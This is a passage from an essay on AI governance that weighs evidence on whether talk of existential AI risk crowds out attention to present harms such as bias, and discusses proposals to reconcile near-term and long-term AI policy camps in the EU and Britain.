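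The complaint is partly about evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that once people give a guess about general AI a probability, they start to treat it as a fixed assumption in every other policy decision. This warning about invented numbers is fair, but it applies equally to the assumption that general AI is decades away, which American and British officials relied on for years.

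Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Another group read about immediate risks such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

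Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the capability rating for those harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

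In one exception, people in the second experiment who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if all were false (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). After they adjusted for testing so many hypotheses, the result narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

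The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not quickly make people indifferent to bias or lost jobs. Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones (University of Zurich). However, five headlines may not have the same effect as a year of news coverage, and participants from an online panel may differ from the wider public. The main test also measured how reading about extinction affects concern about present harms, so it doesn't show whether talk of trustworthy AI makes people less worried about loss of control.

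The experiments also don't show how ministries behave. A reader can worry about two dangers at once, but if a unit with 40 staff moves ten of them to tests for loss of control, it has ten fewer people to examine discrimination. The unit may also gain posts because ministers are frightened, in which case neither subject need lose staff. In 2025 Britain's institute kept its work on severe risks and dropped its work on bias, which is the kind of displacement Crawford feared, though ministers may have been responding more to Washington than to talk of extinction. *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that its focus on catastrophe is gaining influence there. In 2026, at least, the people inside the Commission with most reason to complain of crowding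 out may have been those working on present harms.

Politicians may win more public support for frontier rules by talking about everyday harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

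### Proposals to join the two concerns

Some researchers tried to end the rivalry before ChatGPT. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, thought the two camps should stop arguing about dates, since both had an interest in AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people worried about the distant future should care about present policies and collaborations, because these could shape long-term outcomes. They also argued that people concerned with privacy or bias could benefit from the long-term camp's forecasting and planning for unlikely events.

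Stix and Maas turned this into a method by borrowing from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. One person might want limits on publishing dangerous research because criminals could use it, and another because it could lead sooner to systems nobody can control. Both people can vote for the same rule without settling which danger is greater.

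As a warning, Stix and Maas described the 2003 public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, which reduced a complicated field to a caricature. They contrasted the two men with the scientists who, by agreeing on concrete goals, helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

They also saw that such an agreement could break down when circumstances changed, or cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. Worst of all, it might settle on broad principles that everyone could accept but nobody could apply. The phrase "trustworthy AI" had some of this weakness by 2021, particularly in international texts that didn't define it. The AI Act's list of systemic risks is a more successful example, because it requires developers to assess and reduce both discriminatory content and problems of control, even if a particular legislator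 was persuaded by only one of them.

Stix and Maas suggested four areas for cooperation, which were research norms, military AI, disinformation and people's political autonomy. Present harms in these areas already gave both camps a reason to act. Testing models for loss of control was not on the list. That choice was realistic in 2021, but it shows that an alliance built on shared interests will tend to leave out a danger if no present-day version of it worries the other camp.

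### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how the EU would have responded to ChatGPT if it had not spent four years on trustworthy AI. Britain is a poor comparison because it also differed from the EU in its legal system, its AI companies and its ministers' contacts with researchers on extreme risks. EU legislators also borrowed their wording on control from the British summit, so the two cases were not independent. ChatGPT changed forecasts, public attention and the money at stake at the same time, so the dates alone can't show which of these made governments act.

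More texts would not solve this. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, studied 22 European strategies, interviewed people and observed three drafting committees for six months, but said they could not trace the documents' effects on anyone's behaviour. Internal notes from 2020 and 2021 would be more useful, especially any in which Commission officials considered duties for general-purpose models and explained why they left them out.

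The closest thing to such a record concerns early 2019, when the expert group drafting the ethics guidelines argued over whether the danger from general AI was realistic, then cut most of the passage on it. Its 52 members would probably have had the same argument if the Commission had asked them for guidelines on "safe AI".
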